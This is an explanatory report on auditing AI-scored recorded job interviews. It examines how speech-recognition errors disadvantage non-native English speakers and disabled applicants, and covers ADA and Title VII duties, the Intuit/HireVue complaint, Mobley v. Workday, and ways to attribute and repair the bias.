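The best evidence that an interview score is job related and consistent with business necessity is a validity study that uses the transcripts the system produces, for a similar job, with enough people from the affected group. A study based on human transcripts would overstate the validity of a score based on automatic speech recognition (ASR).

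A correlation with job performance may justify using the interview, but it doesn't show that the transcription errors are necessary, so a claimant can still propose a more accurate ASR service as a less discriminatory alternative. To test this, the auditor runs the same recordings through the proposed service, scores the new transcripts, and compares the impact ratio and validity with those from the original service.

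Suppose a rival service halves the extra gap in the invented example, reducing *d* from 0.30 to 0.25. If the cutoff is set so that 250 of the 500 English speakers pass, about 201 of the 500 others would pass instead of 191, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.80. If the new transcripts are also less noisy, validity should rise slightly. A claimant would then be in an unusually favorable position, because reducing adverse impact often lowers validity somewhat.

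The employer could reasonably reply that the new service would cost more, or that the scoring model may work less well with its transcripts. If 1,000 applicants each give five answers of 1.75 minutes, there are about 8,750 minutes of audio, so a service that charged one cent more per minute (another invented figure) would add less than $90. Integrating and testing the service would cost far more, though a vendor could spread that expense over many customers. If the scoring model does work less well, the employer should be able to show it with scores from both services' transcripts.

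Switching to typed answers is a less certain alternative. It would eliminate transcription errors, but the Amazon researchers cite evidence that spoken answers produce smaller differences between groups than written ones. They also suggest a simpler measure, in which a system could warn applicants about severe audio problems during the test so that they can fix them. Such problems affected between 1.5% and 3% of their recordings, and the ASR service's confidence values helped to identify them.

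An applicant will find it hard to prove that the employer refused a better alternative unless the employer's own audit found a better service at a similar price and the employer kept the old one.

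## Finding harm to disabled applicants that group ratios miss

Comparing averages works when each group has a few hundred people, but disabled applicants rarely form a group that large. A hiring round may include only two or three people whose speech the software handles badly, and they may not have told the employer about their disability. US disability law also protects each qualified applicant individually, so a good average for disabled applicants is a weak defense.

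### Why the four-fifths rule works badly

In the invented example, 441 of the 1,000 applicants pass when the model scores the ASR transcripts. Suppose ten of the 1,000 have a speech disability. The impact ratio is 0.91 if four of the ten pass, but 0.68 if three pass. Even if their disabilities had no effect on their scores, three or fewer would pass more than a quarter of the time.

Combining different disabilities makes the group larger but can hide the problem. Suppose 50 applicants have a disability, and 48 of them have conditions that don't affect a recorded interview, such as diabetes. Twenty-one of these 48 pass, about the usual rate. The other two applicants are deaf, and both fail because of their transcripts. The pass rate is then 42% for disabled applicants and 44% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.95, even though every deaf applicant failed.

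An auditor usually can't calculate these ratios anyway. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally bars employers from asking applicants before a job offer whether they have a disability (U.S. Code, *Discrimination*). An employer that collects first language on a voluntary form therefore can't just add a question about disability, and many people would not answer it. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026), a review of research on atypical speech, cites a survey in which over 70% of people who stutter thought their speech limited their employability.

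### What the ADA requires

Under the ADA, a test that tends to exclude disabled people is lawful only if it is job related and consistent with business necessity. This rule applies even if the test excludes only one qualified disabled person. A person is qualified if they can do the essential parts of the job, with or without a reasonable accommodation. A reasonable accommodation is a change that removes a barrier without causing the employer undue hardship.

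The ADA also has a rule about tests for people with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. The results must reflect what the test is meant to measure, not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. An adaptability score that falls because an ASR service can't recognize a deaf applicant's speech seems to be just what this rule is meant to prevent.

The Uniform Guidelines don't apply to the ADA, according to the EEOC's interpretive guidance in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*. The four-fifths rule therefore has no official role under the ADA, and rescinding the Guidelines would not weaken a disabled applicant's claim. Under the guidance, employers also cannot use a criterion to exclude someone who could meet it with an accommodation, even if the criterion relates to an essential part of the job.

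The EEOC also continues to enforce the ADA, although HR Dive reports that it has withdrawn its documents on AI and workplace discrimination. The agency filed 34 ADA lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). More recently, it accused UPS of dropping contact with a deaf applicant who needed an interpreter (Romero, 2026, *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*). Applicants can also sue under the ADA themselves. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, California has made clear since October 2025 that its accommodation rules cover automated assessments, including video interview analysis.

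The ADA's duty to accommodate covers only limitations the employer knows about, so the applicant usually has to ask. An applicant who doesn't know that software will transcribe and score the interview has little reason to ask for an accommodation.

### How transcription can fail two applicants

A hypothetical deaf applicant speaks English with a deaf accent. A recorded interviewer asks how she adapted to a sudden change at work. The video has no subtitles, so she relies on her browser's automatic captions, which turn "sudden change" into "certain range". She guesses at the question and says, "I rerouted the orders and retrained two colleagues." The ASR service transcribes her answer as three unconnected words.

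What happens next depends on the employer's rule for unusable transcripts. If a person reviews the recording, she still has a chance. If the system offers a retake, the transcription will probably fail again, because a retake can fix background noise but her voice and the ASR service will be the same. If her application is still incomplete at the deadline, an automatic rule may reject it. The log will then show an unfinished application, and nobody will have considered her answer.

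A slightly better transcript could be worse for the applicant than one too short to score. If the transcription service returns enough wrong words to meet the minimum length, the model will score them and the recruiter will see an ordinary low score.

An applicant who stutters gives the same answer, but repeats the first syllable of "rerouted" and is silent for several seconds before "retrained". The service may transcribe the repetitions as extra words, or treat the silence as the end of the answer and lose the second half. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite word error rates of up to 49% for people with severe stutters, and research showing that voice systems cut many people off in the middle of a command. A time limit can also cut the applicant off, however good the ASR service is.

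A substitution test would miss some of this harm. If the recording stops too early, the reference transcript stops there too. If the applicant misread the question, a perfect transcript of her answer will still get a low score. Some people who stutter avoid words they find difficult, so an applicant might say "changed" instead of "rerouted" and give a vaguer answer that the software transcribes perfectly. To find these problems, the auditor has to look at the whole interview from the applicant's side.

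### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the legal group Public Justice and others filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) announced the complaint, which relies on the ADA, Title VII and Colorado law. The applicant, known as D.K., is a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked seasonally since 2019 for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax.

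This account comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which no agency or court is known to have ruled on. D.K. had led tax staff for three seasons and received a bonus every year. When she was in an earlier role, Intuit's software misrecognized her speech and reported that she was departing from her customer service scripts. Her supervisors told her they couldn't fix the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023, she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

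In 2024, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The invitation gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. She knew from experience how to request them and asked for live captions typed by a trained person. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option. She used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August. In September, she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

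The companies deny wrongdoing. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that the complaint rests on a mistaken assumption because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

| Issue | Allegation | Companies' answer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | Poor speech recognition "likely" lowered her score | Intuit did not use HireVue's AI assessment | Settings for this vacancy, and any transcript or score |
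| Captions | Intuit promised subtitles that weren't there | Intuit accommodates all candidates | The emails, and the interview as she saw it |
| Feedback | D.K. believed HireVue's automated analysis produced it | No specific public answer | Records of who or what wrote it |

The evidence about captions is much stronger than the evidence about transcription. The ACLU gives no transcript or score for D.K. and cites general research to argue that speech recognition probably hurt her. If HireVue is right, the transcription claim largely fails, but the caption claim still holds, because it doesn't matter who or what scored her answers if she couldn't follow the questions.

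Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, Bussing writes that "the transcripts of the interview were a mess", but the complaint doesn't describe any transcript of D.K.'s answers.

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public finding, settlement or lawsuit. Bussing notes that outsiders can see little of a case an agency is handling, so something may have happened privately. The EEOC's 2025 plan to close charges based solely on disparate impact may not end this one, because D.K. also alleges a failure to accommodate.

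### Testing with disabled participants

The auditor pays people with speech disabilities to help measure transcription errors, and these participants can also go through the employer's real application process, from the invitation to the final message. Deaf people should join them, including some who speak and some who sign. Recruiting participants from outside the applicant pool lets the auditor ask about their disabilities without questioning job applicants.

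A small test can find a serious problem but can't show that there isn't one. If a problem affects a share *p* of people with a certain disability, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will encounter it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A test with five participants has an 83% chance of revealing a problem that affects 30% of people, and a 41% chance if the problem affects 10%. Even if all five get through without trouble, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

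Participants should also answer the same questions in whatever format suits them, such as typing or signing through an interpreter. Experts can then rate those answers. If someone's signed answer earns a four and the automated interview gives the same person a two, the auditor has good reason to look for a barrier. Half the participants should do the automated interview first and the other half second, because people improve with practice.

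#### Examining failures one by one

The auditor should then look at real applications that went wrong, which doesn't require knowing who is disabled. The auditor can search the logs for empty or very short transcripts, passages marked "[inaudible]", long silences, repeated retakes, answers that ran out of time and applications abandoned after the invitation. For these applications, a reviewer should listen to every recording that exists and write down what the applicant said, what the software produced and what happened next, without guessing at a diagnosis.

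This takes little time. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants had unusable transcripts (an invented figure) and each recorded about nine minutes of answers, the reviewer would have about three hours of audio to review. During the audit, the employer should turn off any rule that automatically rejects applicants for having no score.

#### Checking that accommodations work

A participant should start with only the invitation and try to get an accommodation. The invitation should mention any software that will transcribe and score the answers, and give a contact that doesn't require a phone call. The employer should reply before the deadline or extend it, and should wait to score the answers until the accommodation is in place. Otherwise a recruiter may see a low score before the participant gets help.

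The participant then has to use the accommodation in the actual interview. If Intuit's reply to D.K. was as she describes, an auditor could have found that subtitles were missing by opening the interview and looking for the subtitle button.

For each request, the employer should record:

- when the applicant asked, and what for
- when the employer replied, and what it offered
- whether the accommodation worked
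- whether the deadline and the scoring waited for it
- what happened to the application

These records can protect either side. *Appeals court sides with employer that rejected deaf ambulance driver* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes a case the employer won after the applicant stopped discussing accommodation. An employer with no dated record would struggle to prove that the applicant had stopped. Recruiters who choose among applicants should not have access to the records.

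Receiving no accommodation requests from a large applicant pool is a bad sign, because applicants may have been unable to find the contact or afraid to use it. D.K. says she was afraid that asking to skip the HireVue interview would hurt her chances.

#### Captions for the applicant

Captions need their own accuracy check, and one wrong word in a question can do more damage than several in an answer. The auditor should play each question on a phone and a computer and compare the captions with what the interviewer says.

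Recorded questions are easier to caption than live interviews because the employer knows the words in advance. It can write accurate subtitles once, use them for everyone, and keep the question on screen while the applicant answers, so it has little reason to make applicants rely on a browser's automatic captions. In live interviews, automatic captions may not be good enough for technical vocabulary, so the employer should be ready to provide a human captioner or a qualified interpreter. D.K. didn't ask for an interpreter because, in her experience, those Intuit provided couldn't handle complex tax terms.

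### Alternatives, and whether they measure the same thing

*Written answers* avoid speech recognition. They suit many people who stutter, but may be a poor choice for a deaf applicant whose first language is American Sign Language, or for someone with dyslexia. People write differently from how they talk, so a model trained on speech transcripts may score written answers inaccurately. Human raters are safer until the employer has tested the model on written answers.

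*Human review* avoids relying on a bad transcript, but reviewers may be prejudiced. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite studies in which hiring panels were less likely to recommend people who stutter for jobs that involve communication. Reviewers may also be stricter or more lenient than the model. To check, the employer can have them rate a random sample of other interviews without seeing the model's scores. If their ratings average 0.2 points below the model's, the employer needs to adjust for the difference before ranking the two sets together.

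*A different assessment*, such as a work sample, may be closer to the job. For an internal candidate like D.K., the employer might learn more from years of performance records than from a dozen recorded answers. But a new test can exclude different people. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint in California against Criteria Corporation, mainly over a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The complaint alleges, though this is not yet proven, that the test resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people.

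Typed answers and work samples measure partly different things from a spoken interview, which makes applicants harder to compare. Typing gives people time to revise, and a work sample may show little about how someone handles a surprise. An employer can estimate the effect of format by having volunteers answer similar questions in speech and in the alternative format, though the difference may not be the same for disabled applicants.

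But the original score isn't comparable either if the transcript is mostly wrong. In that case, the employer is choosing between a somewhat different measure of adaptability and a number that barely measures it. The EEOC took a similar view in its 1992 *Technical Assistance Manual*, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. Under the manual, employers have to test people in a format that doesn't require the impaired skill, unless the test is designed to measure that skill.

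The objection is strongest when speaking is part of the job. Human listeners can test how clearly disabled applicants speak, as they can for applicants with accents, but the employer should also consider accommodations available on the job, such as captioned calls. D.K. says customers she spoke to by phone rated her well while Intuit's software was marking her down.

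## Finding the component responsible and correcting it

An auditor who finds a gap in pass rates still has to work out where it comes from. Otherwise an employer might pay for a new ASR service when the scoring model causes more of the gap. The substitution test measures the effect of one component. When two components contribute, the auditor has to replace each one alone and then both together, because correcting one can change the other's effect.

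### Dividing the gap

In the invented example, half of the applicants whose first language is English pass, compared with about 38% of the others, a gap of 12 percentage points. Reference transcripts narrow the gap to 8 points. To test the scoring model, the auditor replaces it with trained human raters, who read the transcripts without hearing the voices or knowing anyone's first language. The table gives the gap for each combination of transcript and scorer. The auditor moves the cutoff each time so that half the English group passes.

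| | Scoring model | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASR transcripts | 12 points | 9 points |
| Reference transcripts | 8 points | 7 points |

The two replacements together narrow the gap by 5 points, but each one's contribution depends on the order. If the auditor corrects the transcripts first, the gap narrows by 4 points, and using human raters then narrows it by 1 more. If the auditor brings in the human raters first, the gap narrows by 3 points, and correcting the transcripts then narrows it by 2 more.

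The effects overlap because human raters can correct some transcription errors themselves, for example by guessing that "rooted" should be "rerouted", so they have less to correct when the transcripts are accurate.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each component's contribution over every possible order:

ASR service = ½[(12 − 8) + (9 − 7)] = 3 points

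scoring model = ½[(12 − 9) + (8 − 7)] = 2 points.

The order that matters here is the order of repair. An employer can repair either the transcription component or the scoring component first, even though transcription always comes before scoring.

Each added component doubles the number of pipeline versions required, so three components require eight versions and five require 32. That is expensive if one of the replacements is a panel of human raters, so an auditor may want to treat closely linked tools as a single component.

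Researchers have mostly used Shapley values to divide unfairness among a model's inputs. For example, *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) found that age, working hours and marital status generated unfairness between men and women in a standard census dataset. *Who's responsible?* (2019) is a closer precedent because it divides unfairness between a learning algorithm and its training data. In one test, two algorithms differed in equity by 22.9 points, and the paper attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and the rest to the data.

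### What the shares mean

The ASR service's 3 points are an average and don't predict the effect of a particular repair. Correcting the transcripts will narrow the gap by 4 points if the employer keeps the scoring model, but by 2 if it has already switched to human raters. The employer should therefore use the four gaps in the table to choose a repair. Either repair alone would bring the impact ratio above 0.8, to 0.84 with reference transcripts or 0.82 with human raters. The Shapley shares are more useful for tracking a pipeline over several audits.

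They also don't divide blame or legal responsibility. The ASR share can include problems that the ASR service didn't cause. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that recording practices had a significant effect on accuracy in CORAAL, a collection of African American speech. Both recording quality and dialect differed by location, which made their effects hard to separate. A reference transcript corrects an error whether an accent or a bad microphone caused it, so a new ASR service might not recover the full amount. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) similarly warns that dividing unfairness among a model's inputs ignores how one input may affect another.

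Neither replacement removes the other 7 points. They could come from a real difference in the quality of the answers, from questions that favor people who grew up in the United States, or from raters who mark down unfamiliar phrasing. Calling the 7 points "justified" would be a mistake, since the auditor has tested only two possible causes. The validity methods can help investigate the others.

The auditor can't tell from these numbers whether the ASR service contributes more than the scoring model. With two components, the difference between their shares always equals the difference between the two gaps measured with only one component replaced, here 9 − 8 = 1 point, or five people in a group of 500. If 50 people in each group got different results from those two versions of the pipeline, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly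 −3 to 5 points. An auditor can get an interval for each share by resampling the applicants and recalculating all four gaps.

### Why fair components can make an unfair pipeline

A component can also look fair when tested alone and still cause a disparity when combined with another. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) analyzed several ways of combining decisions and concluded that testing components without understanding the whole system can't reliably show whether the system is fair.

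One of their numerical examples fits the common rule in recorded interviews that an applicant with an unusable transcript gets one retake. Suppose everyone in Group B has a 75% chance of a usable transcript on each attempt. In Group A, the transcription software always works for half the applicants and works half the time for the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable transcript on the first attempt | 75% | 75% |
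| Usable transcript after one retake | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| No usable transcript | 12.5% | 6.25% |

Members of Group A are twice as likely to end up without a usable transcript, even though separate tests show that the ASR service has equal failure rates across groups and that the retake rule gives everyone the same second chance. The disparity arises because the ASR service will probably fail again for the Group A members it failed the first time.

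A different rule could reverse the result. If applicants needed usable transcripts from two separate interviews, 62.5% of Group A and 56.25% of Group B would succeed. Dwork and Ilvento treat their example as partly a technicality, because a second chance brings individuals closer together even as the group averages separate. That is a good argument for keeping the retake, but an employer should still offer another way to answer after two failures.

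People who drop out along the way create another problem. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) describe a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. An employee's chance of promotion depends on who else made the team, so hiring and promotion decisions that are each fair can still be unfair in combination. They show that this unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and that naive auditing can miss it.

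In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) worked out when fairness at each of two hiring stages guarantees a fair result. Among people who would do the job well, let *a* be one group's chance of getting an interview divided by the other's, and *b* the same ratio for getting hired after an interview. The overall ratio is *a* × *b*, so if both are 1, good applicants in each group have the same chance of being hired.

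The employer has to judge the first stage by who would do the job well. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who has the skills but a bad résumé because they never received guidance on writing one. A first stage can treat everyone with a good résumé equally and still turn away more good workers from one group. Similarly, a cutoff can treat everyone with a good transcript equally but exclude more good applicants from the group whose answers the ASR service garbles.

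A later stage can't always make up for errors in an earlier one. Bower and colleagues point out that if only one or two people from a group reach the interview, even hiring all of them may not produce a fair result. This is a strong reason to correct errors early in the pipeline.

### Replacing or fine-tuning the ASR service

The simplest fix is to use a more accurate ASR service for everyone. In the invented example, perfect transcripts would close 4 points of the gap, so a better service will probably close fewer. The rival service, with which 201 of the 500 other applicants passed, would close about 2.

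The auditor should compare the services' results for each group and then test the best performer on new recordings. If five services are about equally good, the one that does best on a single sample probably did so by chance, and its advantage will shrink on the next sample.

Switching services may not help if they all misrecognize the same sounds. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial services on speech from the Pacific Northwest. It linked errors for African American speakers to particular vowel patterns, such as pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently. An auditor who can identify such patterns gives the supplier a specific problem to work on.

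The supplier might then *fine-tune* its model, which means training it further on recordings like those it will transcribe. Ezema and colleagues tried this with the tutors whose lead had disappeared in Whisper's transcripts. They trained Whisper on about 8,000 utterances each from Black and white tutors. On a separate set of utterances, WER fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors.

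The gap therefore fell from 12 percentage points to 7. The error rate for Black tutors was 37% higher than for white tutors before fine-tuning and 26% higher afterward. A summary from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes this as a reduction of around a third. Deletion rates show why both the absolute and relative gaps matter. After fine-tuning, the difference in deletion rates was no longer statistically significant, but Whisper still deleted about 35% more of Black tutors' words than white tutors', the same relative gap as before.

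Better transcripts also improved the classifier that looked for productive teaching moves. The table compares its F1 scores.

| Transcripts and classifier | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts, original classifier | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Whisper transcripts, original classifier | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned Whisper transcripts, original classifier | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Whisper transcripts, retrained classifier | 0.52 | 0.51 |

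Fine-tuning recovered nearly half of the classification accuracy lost to transcription errors for Black tutors, and none of it for white tutors. This is encouraging, but the odds of a classification error were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, down from 1.50. The gap between the groups was now just short of statistical significance. Ezema and colleagues don't report how many teaching moves the classifier found in transcripts from the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether Black tutors regained their lead.

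The improvement could be smaller in hiring. Ezema and colleagues kept the test utterances out of the training data, but they don't say whether they also excluded other recordings of the same tutors. Whisper may therefore have learned some of the tutors' voices, whereas most job applicants' voices will be new to an ASR service. An auditor should test a fine-tuned service on speakers who are not in its training data.

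### Training the scoring model on imperfect transcripts

A vendor can leave the ASR service unchanged and try to make the scoring model less sensitive to transcription errors. Ezema and colleagues tried this by retraining their classifier on both human and Whisper transcripts of the same utterances. On Whisper transcripts, the classifier's F1 score rose by only 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors. The gap between the groups shrank mainly because the classifier got worse for white tutors, so looking only at the gap would make the repair seem much better than it was.

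A model trained this way may learn that "rooted the orders" usually means "rerouted the orders", but it can't recover a sentence that the ASR service deleted. Correcting the transcripts first makes more sense. The vendor can then retrain the scoring model on the new transcripts if it works poorly with them. Ezema and colleagues didn't test the two repairs together.

### Sending uncertain recordings to people

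An employer can also have people check recordings when the ASR service reports low confidence, but this can burden one group more than another. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, a 2020 study of models that withhold low-confidence predictions, shows that withholding them can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines how UK law applies to sending uncertain predictions to people for a decision, using lending and reoffending predictions as case studies. If a model has less data on one group, its predictions for that group may be less certain, and a neutral threshold will send more of them to people. Those applicants wait longer, and their results depend more on which official they get. Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing the official every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They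 argue that this is legally safer in the UK, but they aren't sure that it leads to better decisions, because people often misunderstand information about uncertainty.

A warning seems less useful in a hiring pipeline, where the recruiter would still see a score based on a bad transcript. Transcription errors are easier to fix than uncertain predictions, because anyone can check a transcript against the recording, while nobody can look up whether a borrower will default. The employer can therefore ask people to correct the transcript instead of rating the applicant, and then run the usual scoring model on the corrected version. If the employer also holds back all scores until the corrections are finished, no applicant loses a place because their transcript took longer to correct.

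Confidence values can also miss errors more often for one group. In an invented example, 40 English speakers and 100 other applicants have bad transcripts. The service assigns low confidence to 60% of the bad transcripts in the English group but only 30% in the other group, because it often assigns high confidence to wrong transcripts of unfamiliar accents. After people correct the low-confidence transcripts, 16 bad ones remain in the English group and 70 in the other.

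The repair was worth doing because it has helped 54 people. But members of the other group are now more than four times as likely as English speakers to have a bad transcript, up from 2.5 times before the repair. To detect this, people should also check a random sample of the recordings that the service didn't flag.

### Letting applicants correct their own transcripts

Applicants know what they meant to say, so an employer could show them their transcripts and let them fix mistakes before scoring. This would catch errors that routing misses because the software gave them high confidence scores, and applicants would also learn that software is transcribing their answers.

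Most of the work of correcting transcripts would fall on applicants whose speech the ASR service transcribes badly. In an interview of five 260-word answers, an applicant with a WER of 10% would have about 130 errors to find, and one with a WER of 22% would have about 286. Ezema and colleagues cite research that uses the term "invisible labor" for the effort African American speakers put into changing how they talk to such software. Correcting transcripts would add to that effort. Applicants who read English slowly or have dyslexia may also miss more of the errors.

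Some applicants who could edit their transcripts would also improve their answers. The employer could save both versions and have someone compare the changes with the recording, or let applicants mark wrong passages for a person to correct. Correction should be optional and have no tight deadline. It should supplement a better ASR service, because applicants shouldn't have to fix the errors of a tool the employer chose.

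### Why employers can't adjust scores by group

Title VII bans adjusting scores or cutoffs by race, sex or another protected ground, even to eliminate adverse impact. An employer therefore can't add points to one group's scores, although this would be much cheaper than any of these repairs. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added the ban, which ended a similar practice called within-group norming. In the 1980s, US employment agencies used it with an aptitude test, reporting each person's rank within their own racial group. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline, notes that the practice was under challenge as racial discrimination by 1986.

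The ban doesn't mention first language, but an employer that added points for everyone whose first language isn't English would be taking a serious risk, because first language is closely connected to national origin.

Adding points is also a poor way to correct transcription errors. In the invented example, the errors lower the other group's scores by an extra 0.10 standard deviations on average. Adding 0.10 to the score of everyone in that group would give people with perfect transcripts a bonus and leave the scores of people with terrible transcripts far too low. Correcting the transcripts changes each person's score by the amount the errors affected it.

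Some technical repairs also take group membership into account, and their legal position is less clear. Bower and colleagues' example includes an employer that interviews qualified minority applicants at three times the majority's rate to make up for earlier bias. An employer that did this by race would risk a claim of intentional discrimination. Choosing recordings for fine-tuning by the speaker's race is much further from the hiring decision, since everyone then gets the same ASR service. Still, a vendor can reduce the risk by choosing the recordings that its service transcribed worst, regardless of the speakers' race.

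An employer should be able to justify a repair by pointing to measured transcription errors, because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also condemns neutral changes made to alter the racial balance. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for adverse impact.

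The safest time to make the repair is before the next hiring round. Rescoring the current round would help people whom the errors had excluded, but in the invented example, 41 people who had passed would now fail. They might compare themselves to the firefighters in *Ricci*, where the city threw out exam results without a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. If the employer has room, it can advance everyone who passes with either set of transcripts. In the example, that would be 275 English speakers and 226 others, an impact ratio of 0.82, and nobody who had already passed would lose their place.

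### When to test again

A repair changes the pipeline, so the auditor has to check that it worked and that it didn't cause a new problem. Later updates can undo the repair, and how much of the checking to repeat depends on what they changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| ASR supplier, version or settings | Error rates by group, substitution test and pass rates |
| Scoring model | Substitution test, pass rates and validity checks |
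| Cutoff or number of places | Pass rates |
| Questions, job or interview language | The full test, with new recordings |
| Recording software or audio compression | Error rates, substitution test and pass rates, with new recordings |

An auditor can check an update by keeping a fixed set of recordings with reference transcripts and running them through the old and new versions of the pipeline. If no one's result changes in a random sample of 300 recordings, the auditor can be 95% confident that the update would change fewer than about 1% of results. With 30 recordings, the limit would be about 10%. The auditor should calculate this limit separately for each group, because a change that affects few applicants overall could affect many in a small group.

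Suppliers don't always announce updates, so an employer can send the same few stored recordings to its ASR service every month and compare the transcripts with the previous month's. Some services vary slightly from run to run, but a larger difference than usual suggests that the service has changed.

The fixed set will become less useful as applicants' devices and backgrounds change. A supplier with access to it may also tune its service to those recordings. The auditor should therefore keep the set private and replace part of it each year.

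## Assigning responsibility among employer, vendor and supplier

An employer that buys a hiring system usually deals with one company, the *platform vendor*. The vendor may buy its transcription from a *component supplier* that the employer has never dealt with. If the transcripts contain errors, an auditor should ask separately who caused them, who could have found or prevented them, and who is legally liable, because these are often different companies.

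In the invented example, the supplier's software transcribed "rerouted" as "rooted". The vendor chose that software and built the scoring model that reacts to the mistake. The employer set the cutoff, and 19 fewer people in the second group passed. The vendor was best placed to find the errors because it holds both the recordings and the scoring model. An applicant who sues will probably name the employer first.

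Responsibility depends on what each company knew as well as on the causal share an audit assigns it. If a supplier warned its customers about high error rates for certain accents and the vendor ignored the warning, the vendor deserves more blame than its causal share alone would justify.

### What each company can see, change and test

| | Employer | Platform vendor | Component supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
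| Can see | Applicants' groups (if they report them), scores and decisions | Recordings, transcripts and scores, often from many employers | The audio it receives and its own transcripts |
| Usually can't see | The scoring model's inputs and weights | Applicants' groups | Applicants' groups, scores and decisions |
| Can change | Questions, cutoff, retake rule and vendor | Supplier, scoring model and timing of updates | The ASR model and its training data |
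| Can test | Selection rates by group, and whether accommodations work | The effect of transcription errors on scores | Error rates on its own recordings |

No company in the table can complete the audit alone, so each can truthfully say that it saw nothing wrong. The employer may know each applicant's demographic group but can't rescore transcripts. The vendor can rescore them but depends on the employer for demographic data. The supplier can retrain the ASR model but never learns whether a transcription error kept anyone from being hired.

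When many people contribute to a system, it becomes hard to hold any of them to account for the harm it does. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023) and found a similar problem. Many of the engineers worked on modules that other people would build into products, and they often considered the questions in ethics guidelines outside their power or responsibility. The study covered AI in general, but a transcription service in a hiring pipeline is this kind of module.

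Employers are responsible for the hiring decision but rely on someone else's assurances about the tool. It is sensible to ask the vendor about accents, as two recruiters in Sheard's Australian study did, but an employer that accepts reassurance without evidence still doesn't know whether its applicants' transcripts are accurate.

### The employer's own duty

Under US federal law, an employer can't avoid liability for a harmful employment practice by buying it from someone else. Title VII applies to the employer that uses an employment practice, whoever designed it. The ADA is more explicit, and treats an employer as discriminating if it takes part in a contract that subjects its applicants to prohibited discrimination.

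Some states now have similar rules for AI. A Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

An employer that loses a federal case may also have to pay alone. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII had no right to contribution from the unions that had agreed to the unlawful pay terms. An employer that wants its vendor to share the cost of a mistake therefore needs to agree on this with the vendor in advance, as far as state law allows.

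### The vendor as agent: *Mobley v. Workday*

Title VII's definition of "employer" includes an employer's agents. Derek Mobley has used that wording to sue Workday, a US company whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

In July 2024, a federal court in California let Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court was deciding only whether the allegations,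 if true, could support a claim.

On May 16, 2025, the court conditionally certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, which let other applicants join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a lenient standard. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court rejected this objection because the applicants shared an injury, the loss of the chance to compete "on equal footing with other candidates".

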